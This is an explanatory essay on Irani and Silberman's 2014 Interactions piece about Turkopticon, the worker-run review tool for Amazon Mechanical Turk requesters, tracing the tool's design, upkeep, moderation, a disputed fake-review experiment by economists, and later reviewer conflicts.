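# "From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure": Irani and Silberman's Lessons from Turkopticon

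## 2008 to 2013: Mechanical Turk and the making of Turkopticon

*From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure* (2014) is a four-page essay by Lilly Irani, a communication scholar at the University of California, San Diego, and M. Six Silberman, then a doctoral student in informatics at UC Irvine. It appeared in *Interactions*, a magazine about human-computer interaction. The essay is about Turkopticon, a website and browser extension they built to let workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk review the people who hired them. They had meant it to start an argument, but by 2014 workers relied on it to choose jobs. Irani and Silberman claim that design alone cannot explain this change, because years of repair and upkeep made the tool what it was. They add that the ties workers formed along the way may matter more than the software.

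### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon Mechanical Turk (AMT) was an online market for small paid data tasks, which Amazon opened in November 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Amazon first built it for its own use, because vendors kept uploading the same product under different entries. Its engineers could not write software that reliably caught the duplicates, so they set up a site where people did it. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Amazon's slogan for the service was "artificial artificial intelligence."

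An employer, whom Amazon called a requester, posted a task, or HIT (short for "Human Intelligence Task"), such as labeling a photo or copying a business card into a form. A requester could post a few tasks through a web page, but one with a hundred thousand would write a program that posted them through AMT's programming interface. The requester set the price and the conditions a worker had to meet. Workers, many of whom called themselves Turkers, browsed the list, accepted a HIT, did it within the time limit and submitted it. The requester then either approved the work and paid the worker, or rejected it and paid nothing. If the requester did neither, AMT approved the work automatically after at most 30 days. Most HITs paid less than 50 cents, according to *Operating an employer reputation system*, Silberman and Irani's long account of the project up to 2015.

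Amazon's terms gave requesters full rights over everything workers submitted, so a requester could reject work, not pay for it, and still use it. The terms required requesters to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction," but Amazon never defined "reasonable." Requesters had to explain each rejection, but any text was enough, and some typed only "X" or a full stop. Workers could complain to Amazon, but it disclaimed any role in disputes and usually answered with a form letter. Workers also could not claim the minimum wage, because Amazon required them to agree that they were independent contractors.

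Often a program, rather than a person, rejected the work. Silberman and Irani describe a common arrangement in which a requester's program sends the same photo to two workers. If their labels match, the program pays both. If they differ, it sends the photo to a third worker, pays the two who agree and rejects the other's work. A careful worker therefore goes unpaid when two careless workers agree on a different label.

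Rejection did have a purpose, because without it a worker could hit one key a few times, submit the result and get paid. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, made this case in a 2013 news article in Communications of the ACM, *Software Aims to Ensure Fairness in Crowdsourcing Projects*. He estimated that 10 to 20 percent of AMT's workers tried to cheat in some form. He thought far fewer employers did, because a university or a company like Google has more to lose than an anonymous worker. These are an expert's impressions rather than counts, but even Silberman and Irani concede that the threat of rejection seems to deter junk submissions fairly well.

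Irani and Silberman object that nothing checked a requester's power to reject work. Requesters used the same feature to reject bad work and to keep good work without paying for it, and nobody outside could tell which they were doing. They say the feature had "effectively legalized wage theft." Even if von Ahn were entirely right about how many workers cheat, this would still be a problem for the workers who don't.

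A rejection also followed the worker around. AMT tracked each worker's approval rate, the share of submitted tasks that requesters had accepted, and requesters used it to decide who could take their HITs. Take two workers with spotless records, purely as an illustration. One has 500 approved tasks and the other has 100,000. A faulty program now rejects 100 tasks from each:

- The newer worker falls from 100% to 500/600, or 83.3%.
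- The veteran falls from 100% to 100,000/100,100, or 99.9%.

If requesters in this example ask for a 95% approval rate, the veteran will hardly notice. The newer worker needs another 1,400 approvals in a row to get back to the threshold (1,900 out of 2,000), and has to earn them from requesters who still accept workers at 83%. The rate counted every task equally, so a rejection on a one-cent job did as much damage as one on a ten-dollar job.

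Workers had no such number for requesters. Amazon knew how often each requester rejected work but did not show it. In *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) traced many of the workers' difficulties to this gap in information. Panos Ipeirotis, a New York University professor who studied AMT, had described the same gap that year as a "market for lemons," economists' term for a market in which buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. Requesters could not tell good workers from bad, so they paid everyone as if they were bad, and the good ones left. Ipeirotis saw that workers had a similar problem with requesters. Scam requesters had cheated experienced workers, who then avoided all new requesters, so honest newcomers got poor work and gave up.

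### The Bill of Rights task

Irani and Silberman came to Mechanical Turk as outsiders. In October 2008 Irani posted a HIT that paid workers to write a haiku on any subject. Forty-nine workers let her publish their haiku. In *What's Fair?*, an early report on the project, Silberman picks out five that are about whether the writer would get paid. One reads: "Click, Turk Worker / You may get paid, maybe not. / Accept, Click, Submit."

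To find out more, they posted another HIT asking workers to write a hypothetical "Turkers' Bill of Rights." Sixty-seven people agreed to have their answers put online. In the 2014 essay Irani and Silberman list eight complaints that kept coming up:

- uncertainty about payment
- rejections that seemed arbitrary and that nobody had to account for
- fraudulent tasks
- time limits too short for the work
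- long delays in payment
- requesters and administrators who did not reply
- workers bearing the cost of employers' mistakes
- low pay

Of the 67 workers, 35 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejection and 26 of slow payment. Fourteen wanted fairer pay, seven mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task, and eight complained that nobody answered their messages. One worker did not mind losing a penny for telling an apple from a giraffe, but was angry that Amazon took requesters' money and did nothing about the injustices on its site. Several people wanted a union, several others said explicitly that they did not, and three liked AMT as it was.

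Irani and Silberman say that their question, which drew 67 answers, was an invitation to imagine better work rather than "a rigorous survey." They chose a provocative question over a neutral set because it drew stronger and more detailed replies. A question about rights will also bring out grievances, and respondents had picked the task from a list, so 35 out of 67 does not mean that half of all Turkers felt cheated. But the answers do show that workers had complaints specific enough to design around, which was enough for the project.

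There is better evidence on whether money mattered to Turkers, who many observers supposed were working for amusement. Silberman, Irani and Ross report a February 2009 survey of 878 workers in which 91 percent gave money as a reason for working and 42 percent mentioned passing the time. *Being a Turker* (Martin, Hanrahan, O'Neill and colleagues, 2014), a study of posts on the workers' forum Turker Nation, similarly found that posters worked mainly to earn and treated AMT as a labor market. People who post on a work forum are presumably more committed than other workers, though, and the 2009 survey suggests that plenty of others were working partly to pass the time.

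### What they built

Irani and Silberman had a prototype by October 2008 and launched Turkopticon in January 2009. They first thought of it as a way to report requesters who rejected good work without explanation, but then decided that reviews of every requester, good or bad, would be more useful to workers. A developer at Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company that later became CrowdFlower, told them that more than two-thirds of the workers it had data on used the Firefox browser, so they began with a Firefox add-on.

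The add-on searched each AMT page for requesters' ID numbers and put a small arrow next to each requester's name. A red arrow meant Turkopticon had reviews of that requester, and a blue one meant it had none. When the worker moved the mouse over a red arrow, a box opened with the average scores and a link to the full reviews. Workers could see this information in the task list while deciding what to accept.

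Reviewers scored a requester out of five on four things:

| Rating | What it asked |
|---|---|
| Generosity | How well did the requester pay for the time the task took? |
| Fairness | How fair was the requester in approving or rejecting work? |
| Promptness | How quickly did the requester approve the work and pay? |
| Communicativity | How well did the requester respond to questions and concerns? |

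They kept the scores separate because the Bill of Rights answers had shown that workers wanted different things. Some cared a great deal about fast payment and others did not, and a single overall score would have hidden the difference. Each reviewer also had to write a comment, partly so that readers could judge whether to believe them. To protect workers from retaliation, the site showed only part of each reviewer's email address.

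Turkopticon needed reviews to be useful, but in 2008 its makers had no easy way to reach workers. Dolores Labs solved the problem by paying Turkers to write the first 300 reviews. The database served different purposes for the company and the makers. Irani and Silberman explain in their 2013 research paper, *Turkopticon*, that the company wanted a more transparent market in which decent employers would do better, while they themselves wanted to draw attention to exploitation in that market.

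The name Turkopticon plays on the panopticon, a circular prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed around a central watchtower. Prisoners cannot see whether a guard is in the tower, so they have to behave as if one always is. Turkopticon reversed the arrangement by letting workers watch requesters. Its makers hoped that requesters would hesitate to reject good work if they knew workers might review them.

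### A working tool as a provocation

*Critical design* means designing things to raise questions about how the world is arranged rather than solve a user's problem. The term goes back to the designer Anthony Dunne, whose book *Hertzian Tales* (1999) Irani and Silberman cite. *Tactical media* is a related tradition in activist art that uses media to make urgent and provocative interruptions. Turkopticon grew out of a tactical media project about the ethics of using people as computing power. Beatriz da Costa, an artist and professor in that tradition, pushed Irani and Silberman to move from imagining the tool to building it.

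Part of the provocation was public. In *Stories We Tell About Labor*, Irani and Silberman (2016) recall giving the site an "agonistic" homepage, meant to keep a political disagreement open rather than settle it. The homepage compared AMT with other kinds of insecure work that lacked legal protections. They had also put the Bill of Rights answers on the open web, where journalists and engineers could read them. In *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, a 2013 essay published under the joint name Irani-Silberman, they say that a "quasi-fictional" body called the Bureau of Economic Interpretation provided some of the project's support for a while. They add that they had never called themselves artists because they had not needed to.

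In an interview in *Critical Perspectives*, Irani recalls sitting on a panel near a crowdsourcing chief executive who wrote "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook. She took this to mean that a public dispute about workers might weaken his pitch to investors. This is one anecdote and her interpretation of his note, but it explains why Turkopticon's makers thought embarrassment might work.

### The argument about invisible workers

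Irani and Silberman set out the theory behind Turkopticon in their 2013 paper at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They argue that AMT depended on keeping workers invisible. Amazon sold it alongside data storage and processing power, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, introduced it in 2006 as "human-as-a-service." A programmer could send out tasks and get back answers without dealing with the workers. According to the paper, this let requesters see themselves as builders of clever technology, when they were also employers with some responsibility for working conditions.

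Keeping workers invisible also saved requesters money. Dahn Tamir, a large-scale requester, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the worker's pay for the task. The head of a crowdsourcing startup said that his team treated complaints as a sign that its algorithm might need adjusting, but rarely reversed a decision. Workers could put little pressure on either of them, because automatic checks would catch a wrong answer given in protest, and a worker who quit was only one of tens of thousands.

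The evidence for all this is four formal interviews with employers, many conversations at industry events and four years of running Turkopticon. It shows how some requesters thought, but not how many thought that way. Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice president in charge of AMT, defended showing requesters so little about workers. She told Irani that it made hiring efficient and prevented discrimination by race or gender (Irani 2015, *The cultural work of microwork*). She had a point, since a requester who sees only an ID number cannot turn someone away because of their name. But Irani also heard young engineers at a meetup joke about keeping out Indians by blocking anyone who could answer a question about cricket. Chiarella's argument also does not justify hiding requesters' records from workers.

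Turkopticon's makers wanted Amazon to show those records itself. Silberman told the German trade union IG Metall in 2013 that they had hoped an outside rating system would call attention to the problem and perhaps prompt Amazon to build its own. Amazon could have displayed each requester's actual rejection rate, while Turkopticon had to rely on whatever workers chose to report. Amazon knew about the project, since it bought the domain name turkopticon.com in 2009, but it never built the ratings. An employee of a crowdsourcing startup close to AMT's engineers attributed this, in a conversation with Irani, to the recession and Amazon's global reach, which had made workers plentiful, whereas requesters took effort to recruit.

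According to Silberman, Amazon's executives began saying that "the community" handled the problems. Silberman (2015), in *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work*, reprints a February 2015 email in which Amazon's support staff suggested that a worker sign up for Turkopticon. Irani and Silberman had recognized this problem by 2013, when they wrote in their CHI paper that their tool "sustains and legitimizes AMT by helping safeguard its workers." Workers had come to rely on Turkopticon, but research money was paying for it, which Irani and Silberman called an unsustainable foundation.

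## 2014: The essay's argument

By the summer of 2014 Turkopticon had been running for more than five years, and its makers had found that keeping it going took more labor than designing it. Irani and Silberman set out what they had learned from this in the July–August issue of *Interactions*. They argued, roughly, that workers had come to depend on the tool and kept coming back because it was useful, which kept its criticism of AMT in circulation. In their account, it stayed useful only because people kept repairing it, and those who worked on the repairs together formed ties that might outlast the software.

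### Turkopticon as infrastructure

Turkopticon had more than 28,000 registered users in 2014. They had written 110,000 reviews of 24,000 employers, and the site got 400,000 visits a month. Irani and Silberman say that workers who needed their Turking income for basic expenses often took the tool for granted.

The figure for visits is a little odd. A year earlier, Irani and Silberman had reported about 17,500 sign-ups and 50,000 visits a month, so sign-ups had risen by 60 percent while visits had risen eightfold. Either workers had begun to use the site far more or the two had changed how they counted visits, and they don't explain which. The reviews also averaged fewer than five per employer. Busy requesters presumably had many more, which would leave many others with one or two. Still, about 13,000 people had downloaded the browser add-on in roughly the year after August 2012, so workers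 clearly wanted it.

Irani and Silberman call Turkopticon part of the "ecology of infrastructure" around AMT. The phrase comes from *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), in which Star and Ruhleder studied the Worm Community System, software meant to connect some 1,400 biologists who worked on a nematode worm. Over three years they visited 25 labs and spoke to more than 100 biologists. Most of the biologists liked the system, but most never signed on, and many used the early web instead.

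Star and Ruhleder concluded that whether something is infrastructure depends on who is using it and for what. A cook takes the water supply for granted while making dinner, but a plumber's job is to work on it. They therefore ask *when* something is infrastructure rather than *what* is. They list several signs of infrastructure, including that it sits inside other arrangements, can be used without being set up each time, inherits the limits of whatever it is built on, and is noticed when it breaks.

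Turkopticon fits this description of infrastructure well. It sat inside Amazon's own pages, so workers could use it without changing how they looked for jobs. The worm biologists' system had required more change from its users. In their 2013 paper, Irani and Silberman added a second question, *for whom* something is infrastructure. AMT was infrastructure for the programmers who sent it tasks and forgot about it. By the same reasoning, Turkopticon was infrastructure for workers, but for its makers it was the thing they worked on, as pipes are for a plumber.

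The word "ecology" matters too, because workers used Turkopticon alongside forums such as Turker Nation, mTurk Forum and mTurk Grind, and two Reddit boards, where they traded warnings and advice. Irani and Silberman think Turkopticon's fixed review format made it particularly well suited to holding employers to account.

The essay doesn't measure how much workers depend on Turkopticon. Visits and sign-ups measure only use, and a worker could use the site every day but easily do without it. Data on how much money workers lost when the site went down, or how they chose jobs without it, would help show dependence.

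"Critical infrastructure" in the title has a double meaning that Irani and Silberman never spell out. The project came from the tradition of "critical design," which is design meant as criticism. "Critical infrastructure" usually means systems that people cannot do without, such as power grids, but it could also mean infrastructure meant as criticism. The essay's argument depends on both meanings, because Irani and Silberman want to show that Turkopticon became indispensable while remaining a criticism of AMT.

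### Usefulness and criticism

Irani and Silberman write that they never meant Turkopticon to solve the problems of crowdsourcing, since AMT was too large and the economic forces behind it too strong. They thought a designer could at least shift the debate by changing what people saw on the screen and by continuing to reject the existing arrangement.

Irani and Silberman place this approach closest to "adversarial design," a term from DiSalvo's *Adversarial Design* (2012). DiSalvo starts from agonism, a theory of democracy he takes mainly from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe. Agonists think that disagreement never ends and that democracy is healthier for it, so they distrust politics that aims at consensus. They also distinguish enemies, whom people want to destroy, from adversaries, whom people keep opposing while accepting their right to be there.

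DiSalvo uses two projects to show what this means for design. The first is a program of the American Institute of Graphic Arts in which designers improved ballots and polling-place signs. He calls this "design for politics" because it improves the existing mechanisms of government. The second is *Million Dollar Blocks*, by Laura Kurgan at Columbia University. Kurgan mapped where prisoners had lived, rather than where crimes had happened, and found single city blocks whose residents cost the government more than $1 million a year to imprison. Her maps gave people something new to argue about, though they didn't fix anything. DiSalvo calls this "political design," and adversarial design is a form of it.

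Turkopticon did some of both. It helped people get through a system that somebody else ran, as a better ballot does, and also displayed a pattern that had been hard to see, as Kurgan's maps did. Irani and Silberman claim that its practical usefulness sustained its political role. Maps get attention while a gallery shows them and then need a new audience, but workers kept returning to Turkopticon because it helped them avoid losing money. Each time, they saw somebody's judgment about whether an employer was fair.

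The "generosity" score is probably the best example. Reviewers had to rely on their own ideas of what pay ought to be, and those ideas differed. Irani and Silberman had noted in 2013 that a worker in India might find $2 an hour generous while an American might balk at it. This disagreement is a defect in a rating system, because the average mixes two standards, but it is arguably a success for a project meant to start arguments about pay.

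Making Turkopticon useful also required a compromise. Irani and Silberman were wary of turning workers' experiences into scores, but a worker might deal with many employers in one session and needed to judge each one quickly. They called the compromise "tactical quantification," meaning that they used numbers because they were quick and easy to use, though they didn't believe numbers were especially accurate.

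Irani and Silberman cite the responses of employers and the press as evidence that the criticism persisted. Bad reviews led "more than a few" employers to wonder why nobody was finishing their tasks, and eventually to talk to workers. Journalists at *The Nation*, *The Sacramento Bee* and elsewhere covered the project, a few at a time over several years. This is decent evidence that Turkopticon kept the issue in front of some employers and reporters, but it doesn't show whether ordinary users thought about it. A worker could see a low score for pay and skip the task without considering labor rights.

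A useful tool may also make a bad system easier to bear. If reviews steer workers away from requesters who don't pay, fewer workers lose money and fewer quit in anger, so Amazon has less reason to change anything. Irani and Silberman conceded this in 2013, but the 2014 essay leaves it out. This is a gap in the argument, because the tool's usefulness, which is supposed to sustain the criticism, might also weaken it.

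How much this matters depends on what Amazon would have done without Turkopticon. It probably would have done little, since workers were plentiful and, as Irani and Silberman noted in 2013, Amazon earned its money from the volume of tasks. In that case, withholding the tool would have hurt workers without putting much pressure on Amazon, which seems a good enough reason to have built it. That does not show that the tool did more to provoke Amazon than to protect it, and the essay does not settle that question.

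### Five years of repairs

Irani and Silberman write that design alone cannot explain the form Turkopticon had taken by 2014. Their evidence is mostly a list of chores.

Some of these came from the users. While the site was small, an occasional rant or swear word did little harm. As the number of reviews grew, aggressive language began to drive some workers away, so the makers added an automatic profanity filter and a way to flag reviews. They also invited three of the most prolific reviewers, known as Taintturk, Honuagal and Anne M, to moderate.

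According to the 2013 paper, any user could flag a review, but the site hid it only if a moderator added a second flag. To choose the first moderators, Irani and Silberman emailed invitations to the users who had written the most reviews, then announced on a popular worker forum who had accepted. When no one objected within a week, they went ahead. They decided against letting all users vote reviews up or down because requesters, who were already trying to write good reviews of themselves, could have opened accounts to vote down bad ones or paid Turkers to do it. A few trusted moderators were harder to manipulate, but this arrangement caused its own problems after 2014.

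Other people's software also created chores. More than once, the makers unexpectedly lost days when their web host "upgraded" the server. As the number of users grew, the host limited the site's processing power, which slowed it down for workers. The makers rewrote code to reduce the load on the server, but Irani and Silberman still admitted in 2013 that the service had become slow and that they often failed to deliver the features workers wanted.

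Browsers changed as well. The add-on fetched reviews in the background while an AMT page loaded, so it worked only as long as Firefox and Chrome allowed it to. In summer 2013 Firefox changed its security requirements for add-ons, and the makers scrambled to comply so that Turkopticon would keep working. They don't say exactly what had changed, but it may have been related to a feature that Thayer (2013) describes in *Firefox 23 Blocks Mixed Content*. From 6 August that year, Firefox blocked insecure material on otherwise secure pages, which could have broken an add-on that pulled reviews from an unencrypted site.

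Irani and Silberman use Steven Jackson's *Rethinking Repair* (2014) to explain why this kind of work gets so little credit. Jackson, who studies how people repair technology, proposes starting from the fact that things wear out and fall apart, and then asking who keeps them going. He calls this "broken world thinking." One of his examples is the shipbreaking beaches of Bangladesh, where workers with little more than blowtorches take a modern freighter apart within weeks. Pictures of great ships nearly always show them at their launch or in their prime, and hardly ever being taken apart.

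Jackson thinks people see technology in general this way, crediting innovation to whoever had the first idea and treating repair as lesser work that comes afterward. But he argues that a new idea has only a limited effect until others have "extended, sustained, and completed" it through repair. The early internet grew like this, as engineers ran into the limits of its rules and worked around them. Jackson also asks whether people who fix things learn what designers and users do not. Turkopticon is some evidence that they do. Its moderators took part in forum debates that its makers could barely follow, and they told the makers how reviewing was changing.

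Jackson warns in the same chapter that repair is not always heroic and can serve bad ends, a point Irani and Silberman do not take up. Jackson's extreme example is the routines that kept Nazi Germany's war machine running. Nothing about Turkopticon is comparable, but the general point applies to it, since anyone who repaired Turkopticon was to some extent repairing AMT.

The need for repair also limited what Irani and Silberman were willing to build. They kept the software minimal so that they could maintain it on a small budget, and they say beauty was not a reason. They say they kept their technical ambitions small while still aiming for large social change. This is presumably partly why workers waited so long for new features.

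The list of chores shows fairly conclusively that Turkopticon would have become unusable without upkeep. The line between upkeep and design is less clear. Flagging and moderation were new features, and Irani and Silberman say that they "designed" them. Upkeep also cannot explain why workers first came, which surely had a lot to do with the early decision to show reviews inside AMT's task list. So they are right that design alone does not explain Turkopticon, but it is still a necessary part of the explanation.

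*Now You See It* (2021) contrasts two views of why a technology works. One is that it works because of how somebody designed and produced it, and the other is that people keep it working through constant maintenance and repair. The article's contrast casts doubt on the popular idea that infrastructure stays invisible until it fails. Turkopticon supports that doubt because its makers and moderators saw it all the time, even when workers had no reason to notice it.

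### From an inbox to a mailing list

For years the makers answered users' questions by private email, so only the worker who asked saw the answer. In about 2013 they moved the questions to a mailing list for anyone with a stake in Turkopticon, whether as a user, a moderator, a maintainer or a fan. Other people on the list could read a question, answer it or disagree. Some discussions were about bugs. Others became debates about how much employers should pay, or whether Turkopticon's categories still suited the work.

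Irani and Silberman say that the list's purpose was to build social ties, which set it apart from customer support or a bug tracker. They argue that fixing a shared tool together builds solidarity, because people come to see their problems as shared too. For example, a complaint about the generosity score starts with the web form but soon raises the question of what workers are owed.

Irani and Silberman did not expect Turkers to agree on much, because the Bill of Rights answers had divided over unions. In 2013 they had borrowed the feminist philosopher Donna Haraway's idea that people can form alliances around a common cause without sharing an identity or experience. Avoiding employers who don't pay is that kind of cause. They were also more cautious in that paper about how far such an alliance could lead, calling Turkopticon "an intermediate step" toward a public that could take up larger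 issues together.

Irani and Silberman made a bolder argument in 2014. They wrote that the solidarity and alliances that come out of designing with users "may ultimately matter more" than the technology. They ended by predicting that the relationships around Turkopticon would last, "at least for a while," even if the software ceased to exist.

Irani and Silberman base this on their own experience of running the tool. That experience is some evidence, since few people were better placed to watch these relationships form. But they don't say how many people wrote to the list, and they quote none of them. The tool had 28,000 registered users and three named moderators, so the solidarity they describe may have been limited to a small core.

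It is also unclear whether the repair work or the social ties came first. The makers deliberately picked moderators who were already active in worker forums, so some of the moderators probably knew one another before they worked on Turkopticon. Repair may have strengthened ties that the forums had created, rather than produced them. Testing this would require comparing people on the mailing list with similar workers who used only the forums, and nobody seems to have done that.

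### What they ask of designers

Irani and Silberman address people who study and design technology, and want them to value upkeep more. They warn that a culture that prizes hackathons and quick prototypes risks devaluing the slow work of creating critical infrastructure. The public knows the names of designers such as Jony Ive of Apple and the architect Rem Koolhaas, but not those of the people who repair the computers or maintain the buildings. Their complaint is about how little credit people get for the work that must follow a prototype. It cannot be an argument against prototypes as such, since Turkopticon began as one.

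They also ask researchers to stop thinking of users as customers. They follow the computer scientist Paul Dourish, who had criticized the field for taking the market's view of people for granted. A company wants to close a customer's complaint as quickly as it can. Irani and Silberman would rather keep the conversation going, because people who complain about the same thing may find they can act on it together.

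Finally, Irani and Silberman describe design as one way of taking part in politics, alongside "Twitter, spray paint, and electoral campaigns," and not as a replacement for the others. So a designer who wants crowdworkers to have better pay should not expect software alone to deliver it.

Irani and Silberman say much less about who should pay for the upkeep. Their acknowledgments list a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, a California technology institute and the computer science school at UC Irvine.

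## 2014 to 2016: What running the system revealed

Irani and Silberman's essay showed that many workers used Turkopticon, but not that using it left them better off. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, three economists at the University of Minnesota, supplied some evidence that it did. They found that requesters with good ratings paid more for workers' time than requesters with bad ratings, and attracted workers faster. They got part of this evidence by posting fake reviews on Turkopticon in July 2014, as Irani and Silberman's essay was coming out.

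### What good ratings were worth

To check whether the ratings were accurate, one research assistant picked tasks from requesters with good ratings, bad ratings or no reviews, following a random order. Another assistant, who could not see the ratings, did the tasks. An assistant who knew that a requester had a bad name might have worked less carefully and so brought on the rejections that the study was counting. In the journal version of the paper, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) report these results:

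| | Good ratings | No reviews | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks rejected | 3 of 223 | 7 of 164 | 15 of 211 |
| Average advertised pay per task | $0.28 | $0.16 | $0.28 |
| Average days until the requester decided | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Average pay per hour worked | $2.83 | $1.96 | $1.99 |

Requesters with good and bad ratings advertised the same pay, so workers could not have used it to tell them apart. But tasks from badly rated requesters took nearly twice as long, which accounts for most of the gap in hourly pay, and rejections account for about a fifth. A worker who worked only for well-rated requesters would have earned about 40 percent more per hour, the figure Silberman and Irani cite in *Operating an employer reputation system*.

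One assistant did all this work and was probably slower than an experienced Turker, so the gap is more informative than the dollar amounts. Still, $2.83 is far below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Turkopticon could steer workers toward AMT's better employers, but even those seem to have paid badly.

The economists also tested whether workers acted on the ratings. They invented 36 requesters. Twelve got good reviews and twelve got bad ones, all taken from real reviews on Turkopticon, and the other twelve got none. Over three days, the invented requesters took turns posting the same kind of job for an hour at a time. Each job paid 20 cents for picking out the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt, and workers submitted 1,641 receipts.

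Requesters with good reviews received work about twice as fast as those with bad reviews. In the economists' preferred analysis, which drops the last 12 hours and adjusts for day and time, requesters with good reviews received work 84 percent faster than those with bad reviews, and requesters with no reviews received it 36 percent faster. The quality of the work hardly differed. Using another study's estimate of how Turkers respond to pay, Benson and colleagues calculate that a badly reviewed requester would have had to offer 59 cents to attract workers as fast as a well-reviewed one offering 20 cents.

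The bad requesters the economists invented had unusually low ratings, with every reviewer giving them one out of five on everything. Only about 1 percent of real requesters with that many reviews were rated so poorly, so an ordinary bad rating presumably did a requester less harm. But only 55 of 100 workers in a separate survey mentioned Turkopticon when the economists asked how they chose unfamiliar requesters, so its effect on those who did use it must have been larger than the average across all workers.

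The 2020 version adds evidence from seven Turkopticon outages, which lasted about ten and a half hours on average. Workers kept working during the outages, and the total pay on offer for the tasks they completed rose slightly. But they moved away from little-known requesters with good ratings and toward well-known ones. Requesters with bad ratings were largely unaffected, presumably because the people who worked for them weren't checking Turkopticon anyway.

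The outage data are probably the best evidence of how much workers depended on the site. Most could manage without it for a few hours, but had to rely on employers they already knew. When a small change to Amazon's task list broke the add-on in 2014, though, a few workers reported that they had stopped working because they didn't know whom to trust. The data don't show whether employers paid, which is what workers most wanted to learn from Turkopticon.

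CrowdFlower backed Turkopticon because it expected better information to reward good requesters, and the experiment suggests that it was right. Silberman and Irani recall that its chief executive, Lukas Biewald, counted his own company among the good requesters. However, CrowdFlower ended up with more low ratings than any other requester.

Benson and colleagues see a role for reputation systems in "promoting gig work" where labor law is weak, which is close to the legitimizing effect that Turkopticon's makers had worried about in 2013. The economists measured the effects of ratings within the market but did not study whether ratings led anyone to question the market itself.

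### Experimenting on a tool people need

Silberman and Irani call the study with the fake reviews "ethically fraught but instructive." By their account, they had corresponded with one of the economists about possible studies, made clear that nobody was allowed to manipulate Turkopticon for an experiment, and offered data from the site instead. The correspondence lapsed, and the fake reviews appeared some time later.

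Workers believed the reviews at first. On the first evening somebody recommended one of the jobs on Reddit, citing the requester's excellent Turkopticon rating. By the third afternoon another worker had noticed the similarities, published a list of all 24 requesters with planted reviews, and suggested that fake accounts had written them. Some workers thought somebody was attacking Turkopticon and stopped working because they no longer knew which reviews to believe. Others spent hours investigating when they could have been earning.

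About an hour after the list appeared, the economists explained themselves on a Turkopticon discussion board and promised to pay everyone who had done the task. They later apologized for the frustration they had caused. Two of Turkopticon's moderators complained to the economists' university, whose ethics board had approved the experiment. Turkopticon's makers knew of no formal action by the ethics board.

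The economists had thought workers might catch on, and they changed requesters every hour partly to protect their results. *Research Roundup Strikes Back*, the Technology Policy Institute think tank's digest of new papers, likewise lists the exposure under "potential data hiccups." The problem for workers was that a warning system they used to avoid unpaid work now contained a couple of hundred false reviews.

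Benson and colleagues write that deliberately shutting Turkopticon down would have been "unethical". This is hard to reconcile with the fake reviews, because a worker who no longer trusted any review had no more use for the site than if it had been down.

The economists had to invent requesters to isolate the effect of the rating, because real requesters with good ratings differ from those with bad ratings in many other ways. But workers bore the burden of this method without agreeing to it, and some of them said that the main finding was unsurprising. The economists learned a good deal from their other two studies without showing workers anything false.

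Turkopticon's makers had made a similar mistake. In 2010 they let an economist add code to the browser extension to collect earnings and rejection data from workers' accounts. They hadn't consulted the workers, who were very uncomfortable when they understood what the code did. The makers apologized and removed it.

### Quarrels, harassment and power

By January 2016 Turkopticon had 56,000 accounts, twice the number given in the 2014 essay, and 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. But Silberman and Irani report that only about 1,000 people wrote the 5,000 reviews posted in an average month, and that most of them wrote just one. A dozen or so wrote more than 50 each, so together they produced at least a tenth of the total.

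Reviewing had probably slowed, too. The site had about 106,000 reviews in November 2013, so it had gained an average of about 7,000 a month since then. A thousand reviewers may not be a small number for AMT, whose workforce researchers and requesters estimated at between 1,000 and 10,000 full-time equivalents. But about 35,000 people used the browser extension, and a small group wrote a disproportionate share of the ratings they saw.

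The reviewers also disagreed about what the scores meant. Turkopticon never defined a 5/5 for pay or a 2/5 for communication, and its form asked only for the ratings "you feel best describe your experience." In the early years, this led workers to discuss what they should expect from an employer. By late 2013, the veterans had mostly agreed on what the scores meant and were losing patience with newcomers. One veteran complained on Reddit about "incompetent users" who thought a dollar an hour deserved a 5/5, and said that the scores had become completely unreliable.

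The economists' audit suggests this was an exaggeration, since the scores did predict rejections and hourly pay. But a worker who had to read the comments to find out what a 5 meant lost the time the scores were supposed to save.

In spring 2014, people on the Turkopticon mailing list proposed asking for facts instead. On a draft form from fall 2015, workers would report what a particular HIT paid, how long it took, whether the requester had approved it and after how many days. The site could then have calculated an hourly wage. Workers would still have judged whether a rejection was fair, so the form would not have ended every argument. As of January 2016, nobody had built it.

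In the 2014 essay, Silberman and Irani had hoped that discussions like these would build solidarity. They now wrote that the disagreements could become vicious, "destroying trust and goodwill" and draining the people involved. The mailing list did produce a detailed redesign, but also far more work than a volunteer project could keep up with.

Some workers used reviews to attack requesters. In October 2012 one warned that a requester, a graduate student, would block people and get their accounts suspended. Academics new to AMT often blocked workers just to stop them from taking the same survey twice, not knowing that Amazon might then warn those workers that they could lose their accounts. Seven months later another worker called the student a scammer, posted his email address and account details, and urged people to report him.

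The student received threatening messages, sometimes dozens in a day. After a month of emails with him, Turkopticon's makers censored the comment, which they describe as an unprecedented use of their power at the time. They also heard of workers who threatened requesters with bad reviews, sometimes successfully, to get paid for work that both sides knew was bad. The makers had designed Turkopticon for workers with almost no power over employers, but in these cases the workers had quite a lot and used it badly.

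Some requesters also reviewed themselves, because Turkopticon could not check whether a reviewer had worked for a requester, or was a worker at all. The economists had used the same gap to plant their reviews. Moderators had to judge reviewers by their email addresses, past reviews and conversations with them, and people whose reviews were hidden sometimes sent angry or threatening emails.

Silberman and Irani admitted that all this left a few people in charge. They compared most platforms, including their own, to autocratic governments run by "a small group of technocrats." They thought more democratic arrangements were possible, and workers began to take over the site in 2019. The essay had largely left open who should pay for upkeep. Silberman and Irani now suggested that governments, labor organizations or foundations could support independent rating systems, or that the law could require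 platforms to fund them.

### Design saviors and digital sweatshops

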